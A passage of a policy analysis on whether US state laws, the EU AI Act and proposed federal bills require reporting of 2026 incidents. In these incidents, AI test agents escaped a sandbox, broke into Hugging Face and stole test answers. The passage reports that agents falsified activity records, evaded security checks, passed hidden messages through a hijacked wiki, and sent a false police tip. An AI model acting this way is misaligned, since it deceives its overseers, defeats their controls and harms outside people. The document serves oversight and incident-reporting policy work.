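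After 19 July, OpenAI acted faster than any of these deadlines required, telling Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that. The strongest case for a reporting rule is therefore the earlier warnings, which OpenAI did not make public until August.

### Applying the state laws' definition

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the break-in soon after OpenAI's announcement and concluded that the company arguably had no duty to report it.

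Three of the four categories require actual harm. They cover death or injury from the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so none of the three applies.

The fourth category requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception both occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

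The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena thought this might be deception, but that the agents might also have been using every available means to finish a task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that some had falsified their activity records, which makes deception easier to argue. METR and Redwood Research also found that agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

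*Did it happen outside a test designed to elicit it?* OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking within a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they consider this condition arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law more narrowly, as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording supports Arnold and Llerena, because it excludes only tests designed to elicit the particular behaviour in question. A developer could still reply that testing how well agents defeat security also invites them to defeat the security around the test.

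Arnold and Llerena find that the hardest requirement to satisfy is that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A theft of test answers is far less serious than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that count as a catastrophe under these laws. Better hacking could make an agent more dangerous, but so could most improvements in AI. On the other hand, agents that coordinate without permission, escape and falsify records have shown several abilities that a catastrophe might require.

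A developer's lawyers could reasonably doubt whether each part is met. If they put the chances at 80%, 70% and 30%, and treat the three as independent, the chance that the incident is reportable is only about 17%, even though two of the parts are probably met.

Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often cannot answer these questions until somebody has investigated. Reports are supposed to start that investigation, so requiring the answers first makes little sense.

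### California's defence of its law

State officials reached the same conclusion. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A court could disagree with the agency's reading. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the reporting duty as covering death, injury and damage above $1 billion, but leaves out deception, the only category that could have applied.

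A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That limit is harder to justify here, because the intruder was the developer's own agent and the break-in revealed something about the technology SB 53 regulates. The limit is sensible when a criminal steals a company's customer list, since other laws already deal with data breaches. Governor Newsom's office added that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats change.

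Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. With a threshold this high, a company that files no reports may be obeying the law or ignoring it. Even a reportable incident might not become public, since developers report to the state, according to KQED. Other companies could then remain unaware that their own test environments had the same weakness.

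### Other agent incidents in 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Meta disclosed soon afterwards that its agents had gained unauthorised access. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents, in which its models had submitted forms to a real US government website and sent a false tip to the police (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

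| Incident | What the agents did | Who found it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outside organisations (Anthropic) | Entered their systems after a misconfigured test environment let the agents online | Anthropic, in its review | 30 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Occupied a dormant site for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages | Outside researchers | September |
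| US visa forms (Anthropic) | Filed 20 incomplete applications on the live site after a practice form failed to load | Anthropic, which told the government | October |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Sent a false tip in July | Anthropic, in late September | October |

The visa applications and the police tip would probably fall outside the state definition too, because nobody was hurt and an agent that misleads the police has not necessarily deceived its developer.

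A reporting deadline starts only when the company knows about the incident. Anthropic took about two months to notice the police tip, then told the department in early October. A 72-hour deadline might have sped up that notice by a few days, but it would not have shortened the two months. It could have made more difference in the German wiki incident, because OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

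These incidents cannot show which developer has the safest agents, because a company that searches its old records will find more incidents than one that does not. KQED notes that silence from other developers does not mean they have had no escapes.

### The European inquiries

The EU has received at least one report, which OpenAI filed about the German wiki. The Commission confirmed receiving it but would not disclose when OpenAI had sent it. The date matters because Article 55 of the AI Act requires such reports "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for several kinds of serious harm, but The Next Web points out that neither deadline clearly applies to an agent that misbehaves without causing measurable damage.

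The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said such requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss losses of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

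Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, as summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Any investigation will have to address Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models already on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally.

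One possible reply is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, as people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg. This would shift the question from whether OpenAI had to report the escape to whether it should have foreseen it. The other is that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. However, the unreleased model ran nearly all of the agents, so an investigation limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would miss most of what happened.

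The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape may not count as such testing. Until a court decides, a developer can reasonably argue that the law doesn't require it to report anything about its most capable agents while it is still testing them.

Küsters contrasts AI incident-reporting rules with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison fits because AI developers run their most dangerous tests before release, often with safeguards switched off.

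### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena propose a lower threshold for reporting, based on what would best improve the government's understanding of risk. This would include unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but a report would not require proof of either.

In October, NIST and two US security agencies issued voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the practices define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A *near miss* stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. OpenAI's discovery in late May would probably have counted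 as one or the other.

**Internal deployment.** Arnold and Llerena want governments to see more of how developers use unreleased models, which may be more capable than public ones and run with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's August request was narrower. It would extend SB 53 to models in training or testing, but only for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover the Hugging Face incident but probably miss the visa forms and the police tip, and perhaps the wiki, where the agents stole nothing. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers.

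The state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. After the break-in, outsiders wanted to know how hard the test environment had been to escape, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before and how long the company took to notice. Arnold and Llerena would give authorities the power to demand such details. The EU's AI Office had to follow voluntary documents with formal requests, which supports their proposal. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, would go further and require companies to publish what their engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents did.

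### The federal incident-reporting bill

The most detailed proposal predates the break-in. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 25 June, a date given by PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of designated models to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of several things had happened. These include:

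- a model attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access;
- the theft of a model's weights, or certain attempts to steal them;
- the discovery of capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction;
- a near miss that only luck or somebody else's action prevented.

The bill exempts behaviour in a test only if the test was designed to elicit it and was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. OpenAI might have claimed this exemption for hacking inside the test environment, but it would have struggled to do so for the break-in at another company. The bill would therefore probably have covered the break-in if the Secretary had designated the models involved.

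The Secretary could issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million a day for continuing violations. In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use its contents to regulate that company or punish it for the underlying incident. Authorities could still use the report to respond to a danger, and could bring a case based on evidence they had obtained independently.

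Other bills would also require incident reporting. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and has four triggers, three of which don't require any harm to have occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

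None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. California does not appear to have amended SB 53 as OpenAI asked, and its legislative session was almost over when the company made the request. The White House's task force on advanced AI declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and appointed an official to design a process for doing so. The practices the three agencies published are voluntary.

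### What wider reporting would cost

A candid report records what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to someone suing the company as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a similar warning that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reports and leave the government less informed.

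Moran's bill deals with this problem by protecting the reports, but that makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A state that learned of an incident only from a report would have to prove its case from other evidence, much of which the company would hold. A narrower protection might work better. For example, a regulator could promise not to penalise a company for a near miss it reported promptly, but keep the right to use reports about incidents that harmed others.

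The authority could also receive more reports than it can study. Suppose five developers each have 80 control incidents a year, and an analyst needs two days to study each one. The 400 reports would take 800 working days, or about four full-time analysts. If there were also ten near misses for every incident, and each took as long to study, the authority would need another 40 analysts. That would be a large team for a new office, and trivial reports might delay work on serious ones.

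To reduce the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report less urgent events periodically, and combine and anonymise some of them. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had the problem under control. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reporting by assessing risks less carefully.

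Once companies have written the reports, governments could improve oversight with little extra effort by sharing them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that limit what officials can share about internal use, because the federal government is usually better placed to handle national security risks. They also note that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

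### Failures at ordinary businesses

Most of these proposals would still not cover the invoice agent's payment to the fraudster, because they apply to developers of powerful models and this failure happens at a customer. The October practices cover training and testing. Even if they also covered agents at work, the fraud would fall outside their definition of a control incident, which excludes incidents caused primarily by an attacker's instructions, such as the fraudster's email.

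Small losses can add up without anyone reporting them. If 300 companies use the same agent and each loses €8,000 to the same trick, the total loss is €2.4 million. Each company sees one bad payment, and no AI law discussed here requires any of them to tell the others.

The provider is in the best position to connect the cases, because customers will complain to it. A proportionate rule could require providers of agents that move money to tell a regulator each quarter the number, total value and main causes of the wrong payments customers had reported. It could also require them to warn all customers promptly when two or more customers report the same trick. The quarterly figures would miss wrong payments that customers didn't notice or report, but the warnings would still help.

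### How to tell whether a repaired system works

Comparing companies' reports with incidents that other people discover independently would be a better measure than counting reports. A rise in the count would prove little, since companies might just have started to look harder.

Suppose developers report 60 incidents in a year. Outside researchers, without access to those reports, find 20 incidents, of which the developers reported 12, or 60%. If developers reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100, and 40 went unreported. The true reported share is probably lower, because an incident that leaves traces on a public website is easier for both groups to find than one that stays inside a company.

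Auditors could also stage incidents. With a senior manager's agreement, but without telling the monitoring team, they could have an agent cross a boundary in a harmless copy of the developer's systems. They would then record whether and how quickly staff noticed, and whether the regulator received a report. If staff caught and reported 18 of 20 incidents, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, so auditors would need to stage more incidents to tell a good reporting system from a mediocre one.

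Regulators should measure the delay before detection separately from the delay before reporting. If companies reported incidents within 72 hours of noticing them but took two months to notice a false police tip, the law would have sped up reporting more than it improved oversight. In that case, requiring companies to monitor agents during testing would do more good than shortening the deadline.

The most important test of incident reporting is whether the same failures stop recurring. OpenAI shut down the agents' message board in early July and resumed its tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to pass messages. A working reporting system would record the first failure, check the repair before the tests restarted and warn other developers to look for the same behaviour. If developers that received such warnings had fewer repeat failures than those that did not, lawmakers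 would have good evidence that the reports were preventing harm.
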